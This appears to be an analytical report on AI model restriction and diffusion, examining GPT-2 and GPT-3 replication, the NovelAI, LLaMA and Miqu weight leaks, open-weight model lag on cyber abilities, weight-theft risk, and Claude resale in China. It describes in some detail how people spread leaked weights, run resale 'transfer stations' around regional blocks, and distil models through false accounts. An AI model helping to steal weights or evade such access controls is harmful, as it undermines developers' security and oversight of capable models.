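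It is unclear how many of the new VPN users were children, whom the law was meant to stop. In May 2026 BMG Research surveyed 2,299 people aged 11 to 17 and found that 26% had used a VPN, while 7% said they used one to reach age-restricted websites, apps or games. Adults could keep their access by proving their age, and users completed more than 69 million age checks on 32 pornography, social media and dating services between July and December 2025, according to Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026). Some adults probably turned to VPNs to avoid handing over personal data, which would not mean they wanted the websites more than before.

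More than 20 US states have also passed age-check laws since January 2023. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) compared searches in those states with estimates of what they would have been without the laws, based on states that had none. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the largest pornography site that complied were 51% lower than estimated. Searches for its main rival, which did not comply, were 48% higher, and searches for VPNs were 24% higher. The percentages have different starting points, so the rival's gain did not necessarily offset the first site's loss. Lang and colleagues think total consumption probably fell.

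The Phoenix Center, a think tank, found that VPN searches in such states rose by 47% in the week the requirements began and stayed high for about 20 weeks. In Italy, the rise faded within days. One possible reason for the difference is that the state laws were meant to last, so new users kept running into the checks.

Substitution looks weaker in the UK. Ofcom examined estimated traffic to 58 pornography sites and found that visits fell sharply at those that introduced age checks. Ten of the 17 sites without checks gained visitors, but their combined traffic remained broadly stable. Some users may have moved to sites outside the sample, and the traffic data may have missed some visits through VPNs.

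The difference probably depends on which alternatives remained available. In the United States, one of the two largest sites ignored the laws, so users could switch to a very similar site. In the UK, all ten of the most popular sites introduced checks, so people who wanted to avoid the checks had to find smaller sites. Similarly, restricting a single AI model should lead more users to switch if a rival of similar ability stays available than if all the leading developers restrict their models together.

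## GPT-2 and GPT-3: withheld models that others rebuilt

Unlike people shut out of Instagram, people shut out of an AI model can build a copy. Outsiders copied two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020). Both cases are old enough to show how long the copies took, and some of the people who made them explained why they built them.

### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that had learned to write by predicting the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. OpenAI published a paper and the weights of a version with 124 million parameters. It held back the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", as ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019) reports. OpenAI released a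 version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model on 5 November.

According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI's original position was to withhold the model, and it changed to a "staged release" only in May. Some AI researchers called the decision to withhold it a smart precaution, and others called it a publicity stunt. The "too dangerous" label was still in use in November, when The Next Web headlined its story on the full release *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). Calling the decision a publicity stunt is partly a claim that the restriction made people want the model more. The coverage can't settle whether it did, because OpenAI announced the model and the restriction together.

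In August 2019 OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The chipmaker NVIDIA had trained a version of the design with 8.3 billion parameters, over five times as many as the model OpenAI was withholding. But OpenAI knew of no public release of a full-size copy, and several developers had followed its example by restricting their own models. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back the largest versions of Grover, a similar model. Hugging Face also adopted a staged approach to release, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a version about as large as the models already public. The critics' argument doesn't account for one developer's caution leading others to be cautious.

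When OpenAI released the full model, it described what it had learned in the nine months since February. In a Cornell University survey, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 they gave the 774-million-parameter version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It also acknowledged that motivated people could replicate a language model even if its developer did not release it.

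The lack of known misuse is weak evidence that withholding worked, because a version nearly as capable had been public since August. More likely, GPT-2 was not very dangerous. Jack Clark, who led OpenAI's policy work at the time, later wrote that justifying present policy by imagined future risks is "a big problem" (quoted in Willison, 2024). In April 2026, Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* compared the alarm over open-weight versions of Mythos with the alarm over GPT-2. The comparison is a fair warning that predictions of harm can be wrong, but GPT-2 only wrote text, while Mythos had already found real software flaws.

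### Two students rebuild GPT-2

Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a full-size copy of GPT-2 between OpenAI's August and November releases. Neither had worked on language models before. *OpenGPT-2* describes how they and their colleagues changed the training objective in Grover's code to match GPT-2's. OpenAI had not released its training text, so they collected web pages linked from well-rated Reddit posts, as OpenAI had done, and removed duplicates and very short documents. The training would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google provided the computing power. On most test sets, the copy predicted text about as well as the original.

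Gokaslan and colleagues wrote that they were replicating the largest GPT-2 model because OpenAI had not released it and they wanted others to be able to build on their copy. They also wanted to show that replication was easier than OpenAI's strategy required. Finally, they argued that large language models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text, so publishing one would help defenders.

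By the builders' own account, withholding the model led to this copy, but the copy made only a modest difference to the timing. An open release would have given everyone the full model in February. OpenAI's staged release made them wait almost nine months, and the students shortened that wait by three months at most. The restriction still delayed general access by about six months, even though two beginners could get around it with borrowed code and donated computing power.

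Other copies may have been worse than they first seemed. Connor Leahy, who also rebuilt GPT-2 in 2019, admitted in *Addendum* that he had mixed test data into the training data, which makes a model look better than it is. OpenAI said at least five groups had copied GPT-2 but did not report how good their copies were.

### Why models like GPT-3 spread

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and OpenAI offered it through an API without releasing the weights. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, follows GPT-3 and eight similar models.

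DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, had a better model called Gopher by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but did not release its weights. People who wanted to download a comparable model waited much longer. The volunteer collective EleutherAI tried to replicate GPT-3 and released GPT-J in 2021 and GPT-NeoX-20B in 2022, but both were far smaller. Meta replicated GPT-3 with OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3 appeared. OPT-175B was about 2% less accurate than GPT-3 on average across 14 tests, and researchers had to apply for the weights. Later in 2022, the research collaboration BigScience released BLOOM, a similar model that anyone could download. In November 2022, Cottier was 90% confident that no clearly better model than GPT-3 was yet available for immediate download.

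The closed release explains only a few of these models. Meta and EleutherAI were the only developers Cottier found that had explicitly tried to replicate GPT-3. Both wanted a model with accessible weights, which the API did not offer. Cottier counts nine other comparable models from before OPT-175B, none with widely accessible weights. These came out of their developers' own research programmes, and DeepMind would very probably have developed Gopher even if it could have downloaded GPT-3.

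The published method mattered more to the leading laboratories. According to Cottier, Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computers but had not realised how useful such a large model would be. Cottier estimates that without OpenAI's papers, anyone else would have taken another six months to discover this, with a range of 1 to 18 months. Smaller groups benefited from the details. EleutherAI saved about a month by reusing GPT-3's published training settings.

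Cottier thinks publicity about what GPT-3 could do was the most important factor in speeding up similar projects. Excitement grew most when people with API access began demonstrating the model on Twitter, not when the paper first appeared. Much of the publicity therefore came from letting people use GPT-3.

Ordinary competition and falling costs also contributed. Cottier estimates that the final training run cost about $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B, partly because newer chips were more efficient. Computing power remained the main obstacle, which smaller groups overcame with help from sponsors. A cloud company gave EleutherAI free computing power, and French research agencies gave BigScience €3 million for BLOOM.

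Cottier concludes that expensive computing and unpublished weights together limited the spread of these models. He estimates that OpenAI delayed the GPT-3 paper by four months and DeepMind delayed the Gopher paper by nine. He thinks both delays probably slowed others significantly. This fits Bostrom's attention hazard, since rivals cannot learn from a result they have not heard about. But many of Cottier's figures are estimates with wide ranges, drawn from a few cases, and the study did not cover leaks or espionage.

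### Copies of models that were free to download

Lack of access is not the only reason people rebuild models. They have repeatedly rebuilt the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI released at the start. bkkaggle (2020), in *How I (almost) replicated OpenAI's GPT-2 (124M version)*, trained a copy while working on a more efficient language model. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy showed that a compact training program could reproduce it in 90 minutes for $20 (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*).

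These small models are an imperfect comparison for GPT-3, because few people would spend millions of dollars duplicating something free. But they do show that a copy's existence doesn't prove the restriction caused it, since somebody might have built the copy anyway. The Brown students probably would not have built theirs if OpenAI had released the full GPT-2, while DeepMind probably would have built Gopher regardless. Meta might not have built OPT-175B if GPT-3 had been open, but researchers would then have had GPT-3's own weights 23 months earlier.

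### How far open-weight models lag in 2026

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag in general ability on 3 December 2026. For each open-weight model, he counted the days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on an index of AI capability. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach its score. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

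Open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) compared models using a cybersecurity index from the research group Epoch AI. The leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

The UK institute's July estimate of four to seven months, which Commey cites, combines results from two kinds of test. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that, on 70 tasks that each tested a specific skill, the earlier GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it had fewer simulations of this kind.

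Estimates of the lag in general ability also depend on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train their models on material that resembles public tests, deliberately or not, so public scores may make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead compared the length of the tasks models could complete and estimated a lag of about 4.4 months.

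The lag between closed models and comparable open-weight ones has shortened greatly since GPT-3. On a combined score from SemiAnalysis, the open-weight DeepSeek V3 roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's release. More recent figures show no clear decline. Epoch AI measured an average lag of three months in October 2025 and a lag of four months in May 2026. In June 2026, Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extended the trend on one index to a lag of zero on that date. Raschka found that the lag on that date was 93 days. Dborin also found that the lag across 18 tests combined was steady at just under five months.

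Most of these figures concern closed models that anyone could buy. The closest measurement for a gated model comes from *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic. About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, they judged that GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities to build complete cyberattacks.

The five-month lag is within AISI's range for openly sold models, so there is no sign that gating Mythos made rivals catch up unusually fast, though one case cannot rule out a smaller effect. Gating may also have slowed rivals by giving them fewer outputs to distill. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for safety reasons. That delay made the lag longer than the technical work required.

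### Whether defenders can use the delay

A few months' delay may still be worthwhile if people use it to prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the delay an "adaptation buffer". She observes that the best model costs more to train each year, while matching any fixed level of ability becomes much cheaper. The fall in the price of rebuilding the smallest GPT-2 is an extreme example. Permanently denying terrorists a particular ability would therefore require controls on more and more people and computers. Toner compares this to a world in which ever smaller amounts of uranium were enough for a bomb, until anyone with a large plot of land came under suspicion.

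Toner would instead use the time between a capability's first appearance and its general availability to make society harder to attack. Infrastructure operators could improve their security, and software companies could build the newest models into defensive tools. Governments could guard against biological attacks by tightening checks on orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. Toner supports limited restrictions to lengthen this period and better forecasts so that preparation can start sooner. But Toner warns that rapid progress could make the period too short, and that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking.

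One reply is that the delay is disappearing. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making cyberattacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concluded that the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep these abilities from malicious users. AISI's measurements partly support this reply, showing that the cybersecurity lag had shrunk since 2025, but Barry's later estimate of the lag was still well above zero.

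A more serious objection is that defenders don't use the time well. Fasano and colleagues report that organisations with access to Mythos found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had comparable models. Aspen Digital replies that Mythos and similar models sped up the discovery of flaws but not their repair.

A public security fix can help attackers until users install it. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 the public code for Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Defenders therefore need to distribute fixes quickly as well as write them.

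Some defenders are much slower than others. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, who says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic, replies that a hospital cannot change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, points out that the value of the delay depends on who counts as a defender, since only those with access to the restricted model can use it to prepare.

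Suppose a team has the same chance of finishing its repairs in any given month. With a five-month delay, a team that needs three months on average has an 81% chance of finishing in time, while one that needs two years on average has a 19% chance. Adding a sixth month would raise the slower team's chance to 22%, while halving its average repair time would raise it to 34%.

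## Leaked weights: NovelAI, LLaMA and Miqu

A leak can make a withheld model available to everyone overnight, whereas outsiders need months to rebuild one. Between October 2022 and January 2024, the weights of three well-known models leaked: an image generator from the start-up NovelAI, Meta's language model LLaMA, and a model from the French company Mistral that became known as Miqu. NovelAI had kept its weights on its own servers, while Meta and Mistral had given theirs to outsiders.

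### The break-in at NovelAI

On 3 October 2022 NovelAI launched a service that generated anime-style pictures for $10 to $25 a month. Three days later, according to Zhang, Yuan and Xiong's *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023), hackers attacked its server and released the model and its training code. Anyone with suitable hardware could then make the same pictures for free. Zhang and colleagues do not identify the hackers or their motive, though giving the model away suggests they were not trying to sell it.

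Secrecy can hardly have created the demand, because anyone who could pay could use the service. Nieman Lab reports that a spike in demand overwhelmed NovelAI's servers around the launch. The model was also an adaptation of Stable Diffusion, whose weights were already public, so the leak mainly gave people a version that was better at one style of drawing.

In November 2022 NovelAI's parent company, Anlatan (2022), asked GitHub to remove a repository that linked to the leaked software, along with 23 copies of it. Anlatan had caught the same user distributing the model once before. By then other developers were mixing leaked models into their own. In *Was the leaked NAI model, or a merge containing it, the base*, the maker of another image generator admits to forgetting which models went into it and says NovelAI's might be among them. NovelAI has since published the weights of its oldest anime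 model for research and personal use.

The leak also reached people who could not have subscribed. Zhang and colleagues say that official restrictions, language and payment problems had kept foreign image generators out of China, and that the leaked model and instructions for using it then spread quickly on Chinese social media. The restrictions seem to have left demand unmet, but this does not show that they increased it, and the service had existed for only three days when the model leaked.

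Zhang and colleagues measured the leak's effect on artists by comparing orders for anime characters with orders for wallpaper on a Chinese platform where customers commission pictures. Their estimates imply that the leak cut the average price of anime characters by 47%, while the number of orders rose by 235% and revenue by 76%. The paper gives these changes as 64%, 121% and 56%, but those figures are differences in logarithms, which are close to percentages only when they are small. The comparison covers just two kinds of picture, so something else that affected only one of them could explain part of the change. Artists who had joined the platform before the leak won 97% of the orders after it.

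### LLaMA's week of restricted access

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and offered the weights to approved researchers. According to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*, the model came in four sizes, and Meta said the second smallest beat GPT-3 on many tests while running on a single specialised chip. On 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests, somebody posted LLaMA on the message board 4chan. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023) reports that the post appeared in a thread for chatbot enthusiasts, under the name "llamanon".

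Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts as shawwn (2023), helped spread the leaked LLaMA weights. The leaker had accidentally left a download link from Meta among the files. Meta sent such links to approved applicants, so Presser thought one of them, not a Meta employee, was responsible. Presser used the link and told other people about it, and Meta shut it off within two hours. Presser then realized there was no need "to accept defeat", left a party and had a new copy online 90 minutes later.

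Presser's response resembles reactance, since losing access prompted more effort to restore it. But Presser had been sharing the link before Meta cut it off, and had a strong practical reason to want the model. It rivaled GPT-3 and was small enough to run on rented hardware. Presser also expected the benefits of such technology to outweigh the harm by at least ten to one.

Restriction also made LLaMA less attractive to Presser at first, whereas Bostrom argues that secrecy may lead people to infer that an idea is valuable. Presser had seen research groups make grand claims while controlling who could check them, and early users had posted poor results on Twitter, so LLaMA looked like another disappointment. The poor results turned out to come from bad default settings in Meta's sample code.

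Meta did not tell The Verge where the leak came from, though it acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process". On 20 March Meta (2023) asked GitHub to act against a project for downloading LLaMA, and GitHub applied the request to a network of 403 linked repositories. This made the model harder to find on GitHub but could not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

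In June 2023 two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the LLaMA leak (US Senate, 2023). They called the leak predictable and asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had chosen them and what it had done to stop them passing the model on. They also asked whether Meta had considered offering access through an API or a controlled environment on its own servers. The senators complained that LLaMA would write a message impersonating somebody's son to ask for money, which ChatGPT refused to do, but this objection would have applied equally to an official open release.

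Researchers began adapting LLaMA almost immediately. A Stanford team trained a version called Alpaca to follow instructions, but held back its weights while discussing their release with Meta. *Runaway LLaMA* points out the irony that conscientious researchers would respect Meta's terms while bad actors used the leaked copy. The senators' letter mentions people using LLaMA to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. Alpaca is weaker evidence of the leak's effects, because approved researchers could build such versions without the leak.

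Stella Biderman, the director of EleutherAI, told The Verge that the leak would damage trust between companies and researchers and make future releases harder. Meta instead became more open. It said in March that the leak would not end its open research practices (Fortune, 2023), and VentureBeat reported that it was still committed to open models after the senators' letter. On 18 July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, free for research and commercial use (Meta, 2023).

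The leak therefore gave the public a LLaMA model about four and a half months before Meta did. If the leak helped persuade Meta to release Llama 2 openly, the public might have waited longer without it. But Meta had been moving toward open release since it shared OPT-175B with researchers in 2022, so the leak may not have changed its plans much.

Llama 2 drew more than 150,000 download requests in its first week, according to Meta's *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2* (2023). Evidently, a model can be in high demand without being restricted. There is no matching count of requests for the first LLaMA, so the figure cannot show whether restriction increased demand for that model.

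### A customer's employee leaks Miqu

Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded an unexplained language model to Hugging Face, and someone posted a link to it on 4chan the same day. VentureBeat reports that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon identified it as an old Mistral model that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked. Mistral had built the model from Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers. Mensch's description suggests the motive was enthusiasm rather than money, but the employee has not given a public account.

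The leaked copy of Miqu was quantised: someone had stored its weights less precisely so that it would run on cheaper hardware. Another user soon converted the file back to a more convenient format. A machine-learning researcher predicted further versions that would beat GPT-4. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that Miqu equalled or beat Mistral's strongest open-weight model in most early tests by users.

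Many people tried Miqu before they knew what it was. Some guessed that it came from Mistral, and the mystery may have added to their curiosity, but its test scores were a good reason to download it anyway. Mistral had marked the file with a watermark, a hidden pattern that, like Meta's download links, could help to find the leaker but did not prevent the leak.

Mensch joked that the uploader "might consider attribution" and did not demand the model's removal. The leak did Mistral relatively little harm, because it had already built better models. Mistral might have responded differently if somebody had leaked its newest one.

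### Thefts and leaks since Miqu

There is no publicly known case, as of early December 2026, in which the weights of a leading language model available only through an API have escaped. The later incidents exposed access or software:

| Date | Company | What got out |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | xAI | A key that gave access to unreleased Grok models |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | 500,000 lines of code from Claude Code, its programming tool |
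| May 2026 | Mistral | 450 repositories of source code and training data |

A member of xAI's technical staff had exposed the key in a GitHub repository (KrebsOnSecurity, 2025). Anthropic published its own code through a packaging error, according to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms and Major Source Code Leak* (2026). The Mistral theft was for money. A group called TeamPCP threatened to publish the material unless someone bought it, according to OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026). Mistral said its core systems were unaffected. The unauthorised users of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 also got access to a hosted model, not its weights.

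This record is reassuring about public leaks but is much weaker evidence about espionage. A spy agency would have no reason to publish stolen weights, and the developer might not notice the theft or might not disclose it. The NovelAI case also shows that weights can leak from a company that shares them with nobody, although NovelAI was a small start-up.

### How leak risk grows with the number of holders

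Suppose that n people hold a model and that each independently has a chance p of leaking it. The chance that a given person does not leak it is 1 − p, so the chance that nobody does is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Number of holders | p = 0.01% | p = 0.1% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.4% | 4% | 33% |
| 200 | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 63% | more than 99.9% |

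The number of holders should usually include every person who can copy the weights, not just every organisation. Fortune reported that 40 companies had access to Mythos. If 40 companies each gave 25 employees a copy of a model's weights, there would be 1,000 holders. If each holder had a 0.1% chance of leaking them, the chance of a leak would be 63%, compared with 4% for 40 holders. A company can reduce its number of holders by keeping the weights on one machine and letting staff use the model without being able to copy it.

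The formula also needs a time period. If p is each holder's chance of leaking the weights in a given week, then 1,000 holders with p = 0.07% have about an even chance of at least one leak in the first week. The LLaMA leak would be unsurprising on those figures, but nobody can work out the real value of p without knowing how many people Meta approved.

The table assumes that holders' risks are independent, but holders may share a software supplier or all feel strongly about the same developer. Suppose p is equally likely to be zero for everybody or 0.2% for everybody. Its average is still 0.1%, but the chance of a leak among 1,000 holders is 43% instead of 63%. Risks that rise and fall together make a leak less likely for the same average p, so the table somewhat overstates the danger when holders have much in common.

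### Leakers who mean well

Someone with access to a model's weights doesn't need to be malicious to leak them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member can take an action that affects all the others. Even if every member cares only about the common good, the action will happen too often when each relies on their own judgment. Their estimates of its value will differ, and the action happens if even one member overestimates that value enough to go ahead.

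Suppose that leaking a model would do harm, but holders misjudge the effect by varying amounts. Suppose also that a holder thinks a leak would do good only if their error is more than three standard deviations in the optimistic direction. If errors follow a bell curve, about one holder in 740 makes this mistake. Among 1,000 holders who judge independently, there is a 74% chance that at least one leaks the model. The curse is one explanation of p, and it implies that carefully choosing well-meaning people is not enough to make a large group safe.

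Schubert (2022) gives leaks of information about weapons as an example of the unilateralist's curse. Schubert's remedies include discussing the decision with other members of the group, deciding as a group, and deferring to what the others believe or do. People who have a model's weights could agree to first ask the developer to release them, though someone convinced that the developer is wrong may not accept a refusal.

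*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle of conformity. People who act against a group's wishes are sometimes right, so a rule that stops mistaken leaks will also stop useful ones.

The three leaks do not settle this dispute. Presser's optimism and Mensch's description of the Miqu leaker both fit the theory, but the curse applies only if the leak did more harm than good. When LLaMA leaked, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish predicted a wave of personalised spam and fraud. In the same Verge article, the researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan replied that earlier warnings about malicious use had not produced documented cases. Meta released a newer model four and a half months after the leak, which suggests that it did not consider the harm very serious.

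When Stable Diffusion leaked before its public release, 4chan users made pornographic fakes of celebrities with it, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*. Stability AI published the model later that month, so most of this abuse would soon have been possible without the leak.

### Restriction or wide sharing

Public weights cannot be leaked, so every leak depends on some restriction. The critics must show that tighter restriction makes leaks more likely. If restriction were the main influence, the most advanced API-only models should have leaked most often, since their developers share the weights with the fewest people and outsiders presumably want them most. In the known cases, less tightly restricted models leaked instead. LLaMA and Miqu leaked after their developers sent the files to outsiders, while GPT-3 remained on servers that OpenAI controlled. Large laboratories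 also spend more on security than NovelAI could, so the number of people with access is not the only difference.

A restriction might still raise p by making a leaker more famous or a stolen copy more valuable. But to increase the total risk, it would have to raise p by a larger factor than it cut the number of holders. If a developer cut that number from 1,000 to 40, p would have to rise about 25-fold, from 0.1% to nearly 2.5%, to bring the chance of a leak back to 63%. The scarcity experiments implied that the number of people seeking a model might grow by half or nearly double. They did not measure willingness to leak, but nothing in them suggests a 25-fold effect.

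There is some evidence that people spread leaked models partly for recognition. Presser was pleased that the post announcing the new copy had more than 140,000 views, and described enjoying work that "makes the rounds on twitter". Recognition explains less about the original leakers of LLaMA and Miqu, who stayed anonymous.

Price has a clearer effect on demand than on leaking. NovelAI's leak saved users at most $25 a month, which would attract many downloaders but hardly explains why a hacker attacked the company's server. TeamPCP expected to sell what it stole, so a higher price might well have encouraged it. No study has measured how p changes with a model's price or prestige. These two motives would exist for any valuable closed model, whether its developer sold it to everyone or to 40 chosen companies.

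### Who steals weights and what protection costs

The formula leaves out thieves who attack the developer itself. In a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues examined how to protect weights from such thieves. RAND describes the weights as a developer's "crown jewels" because the developer paid for the data, research and computing that went into them. A thief who obtains them can use the model without most of that expense.

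Researchers identified 38 distinct ways to attack model weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, Irregular's summary of a report that the company's chief executive co-wrote. They judged which were feasible for different attackers, from opportunistic criminals to the best-funded state agencies, and defined five levels of security. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders, and level 5 should withstand a state that has made the developer a priority target.

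*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading AI companies at roughly level 3. The speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most were between levels 2 and 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. Both are outside estimates, since companies do not publish their level. If they are right, a determined state could probably steal a leading model even if very few customers had access to it.

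The expense of reaching a given level of security varies, and protecting a model's weights also makes them less useful. Meta could have kept LLaMA's weights on its own servers, as the senators suggested, but researchers would have had less freedom to examine and alter the model, which was the purpose of sharing it. Mistral could have offered early customers only an API, but some companies want a model on their own machines so that their data never leaves them. Every limit on who can copy the weights inside a lab also slows some of the lab's own research.

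Suppose the chance of theft from the developer is 10% over some period, and each outside holder again has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights. The total risk is 67% with 1,000 holders and 14% with 40. Removing the last 40 holders would lower it only to 10%. At that point the developer would gain more from improving its own security than from refusing the remaining partners, especially if those partners are the defenders the restriction is meant to help.

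## Claude in China: resale and copying through outputs

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but many Chinese programmers use it at work. They buy access from resellers, which is diversion. Anthropic and the US government also accuse Chinese AI companies of using false accounts to collect millions of Claude's answers for distillation. Distillation can give a rival some of Claude's abilities without the weights, so it combines leakage with substitution.

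### How the restrictions tightened

Anthropic's terms of service exclude some regions, including China, and a customer needs a foreign credit card and a matching billing address to open an account. Until September 2025, Chinese companies could use Claude through subsidiaries in countries where Anthropic sells it. Anthropic then barred any organisation, wherever it operates, that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that subsidiaries might use Claude for military purposes or to train competing models. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put the revenue at stake in the hundreds of millions of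 dollars.

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie, according to Zilan Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*. Only particular uses or warning signs on an account trigger the check. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, writes that no other major consumer AI service had gone this far.

China also restricts access to American models. In *How to Use Banned US Models in China*, a 2025 investigation, Qian explains that the government has explicitly banned only ChatGPT, but its internet filters, known as the Great Firewall, block Claude and Google's Gemini. Anyone who provides an AI service in China must also register it with the authorities. Officials seldom enforce these rules against people who resell American models, but if Anthropic lifted its block, Chinese users would still have to get past the Great Firewall.

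### Buyers and sellers

In spring 2025 Qian looked at listings on Taobao, China's largest e-commerce site. Claude was the most popular of the foreign models that sellers could advertise by name, and its busiest seller had more than 50,000 transactions. Many of the buyers who left reviews were computing students, and some credited Claude with getting them through a course or into a PhD programme. By 2026 the buyers also included professors, hobbyists, software companies and smaller resellers.

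Their reasons were mostly practical. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* reports that academics and engineers told WIRED they preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code. Qian told WIRED that Chinese models clearly lagged behind American ones in programming. In 2025, DeepSeek's free service was also often overloaded, and it refused harmless questions that happened to mention the Chinese Communist Party. Some people had also got used to ChatGPT before DeepSeek became popular, much as Instagram users were already in the habit of using the site when China blocked it.

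Many of the sellers had previously topped up game accounts or unlocked foreign subscriptions. One shop that offered Gemini alongside antivirus software had been on Taobao for 14 years. A newer kind of seller runs a "transfer station", a server abroad that passes customers' requests to Anthropic and sends back the answers. Customers pay in Chinese currency. Other traders supply the station with accounts, and smaller resellers buy from it wholesale. Qian found that almost nobody runs the whole chain, so when Anthropic bans one operator's accounts, suppliers can equip a replacement within hours.

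Nobody has a reliable count of Claude users in China. Qian notes that Singapore led the world in Claude use per person in April 2026 and hints that some of that use came from China, but Singapore's many programmers could also help explain it.

There is little sign that the block made people want Claude more. Qian's articles contain no sales figures from before and after the September 2025 rule, and the reasons users gave were about what Claude can do. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Chinese social media filled with impressions of it, but a strong new model attracts similar interest in countries where anyone can buy it.

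### An audit of resold models

A reseller's customer cannot easily tell which model is answering. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues at CISPA, a German information security research centre, investigated this in *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026). They started with papers from two 2024 AI conferences, 2,113 of which had public code. Among these were 92 projects that used language models through an API, and 21 of those relied on at least one unofficial reseller. The researchers then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same resellers, and repeated the search until no new ones turned up.

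The search found 17 services in 187 research papers. Peer-reviewed journals and conferences had accepted 116 of the papers. Most of the authors worked in places where American developers restrict access, such as China. Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services, and four of the 17 had closed by the time the researchers finished writing. Since the first 21 projects came from 2024 conferences, the market was well established before Anthropic's ownership rule.

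Zhang and colleagues tested three of the 17 services, chosen partly for their popularity. They bought access to eight models from each, for a total of 24 endpoints (addresses where software reaches a particular model). The models came from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, so the tests did not include Claude.

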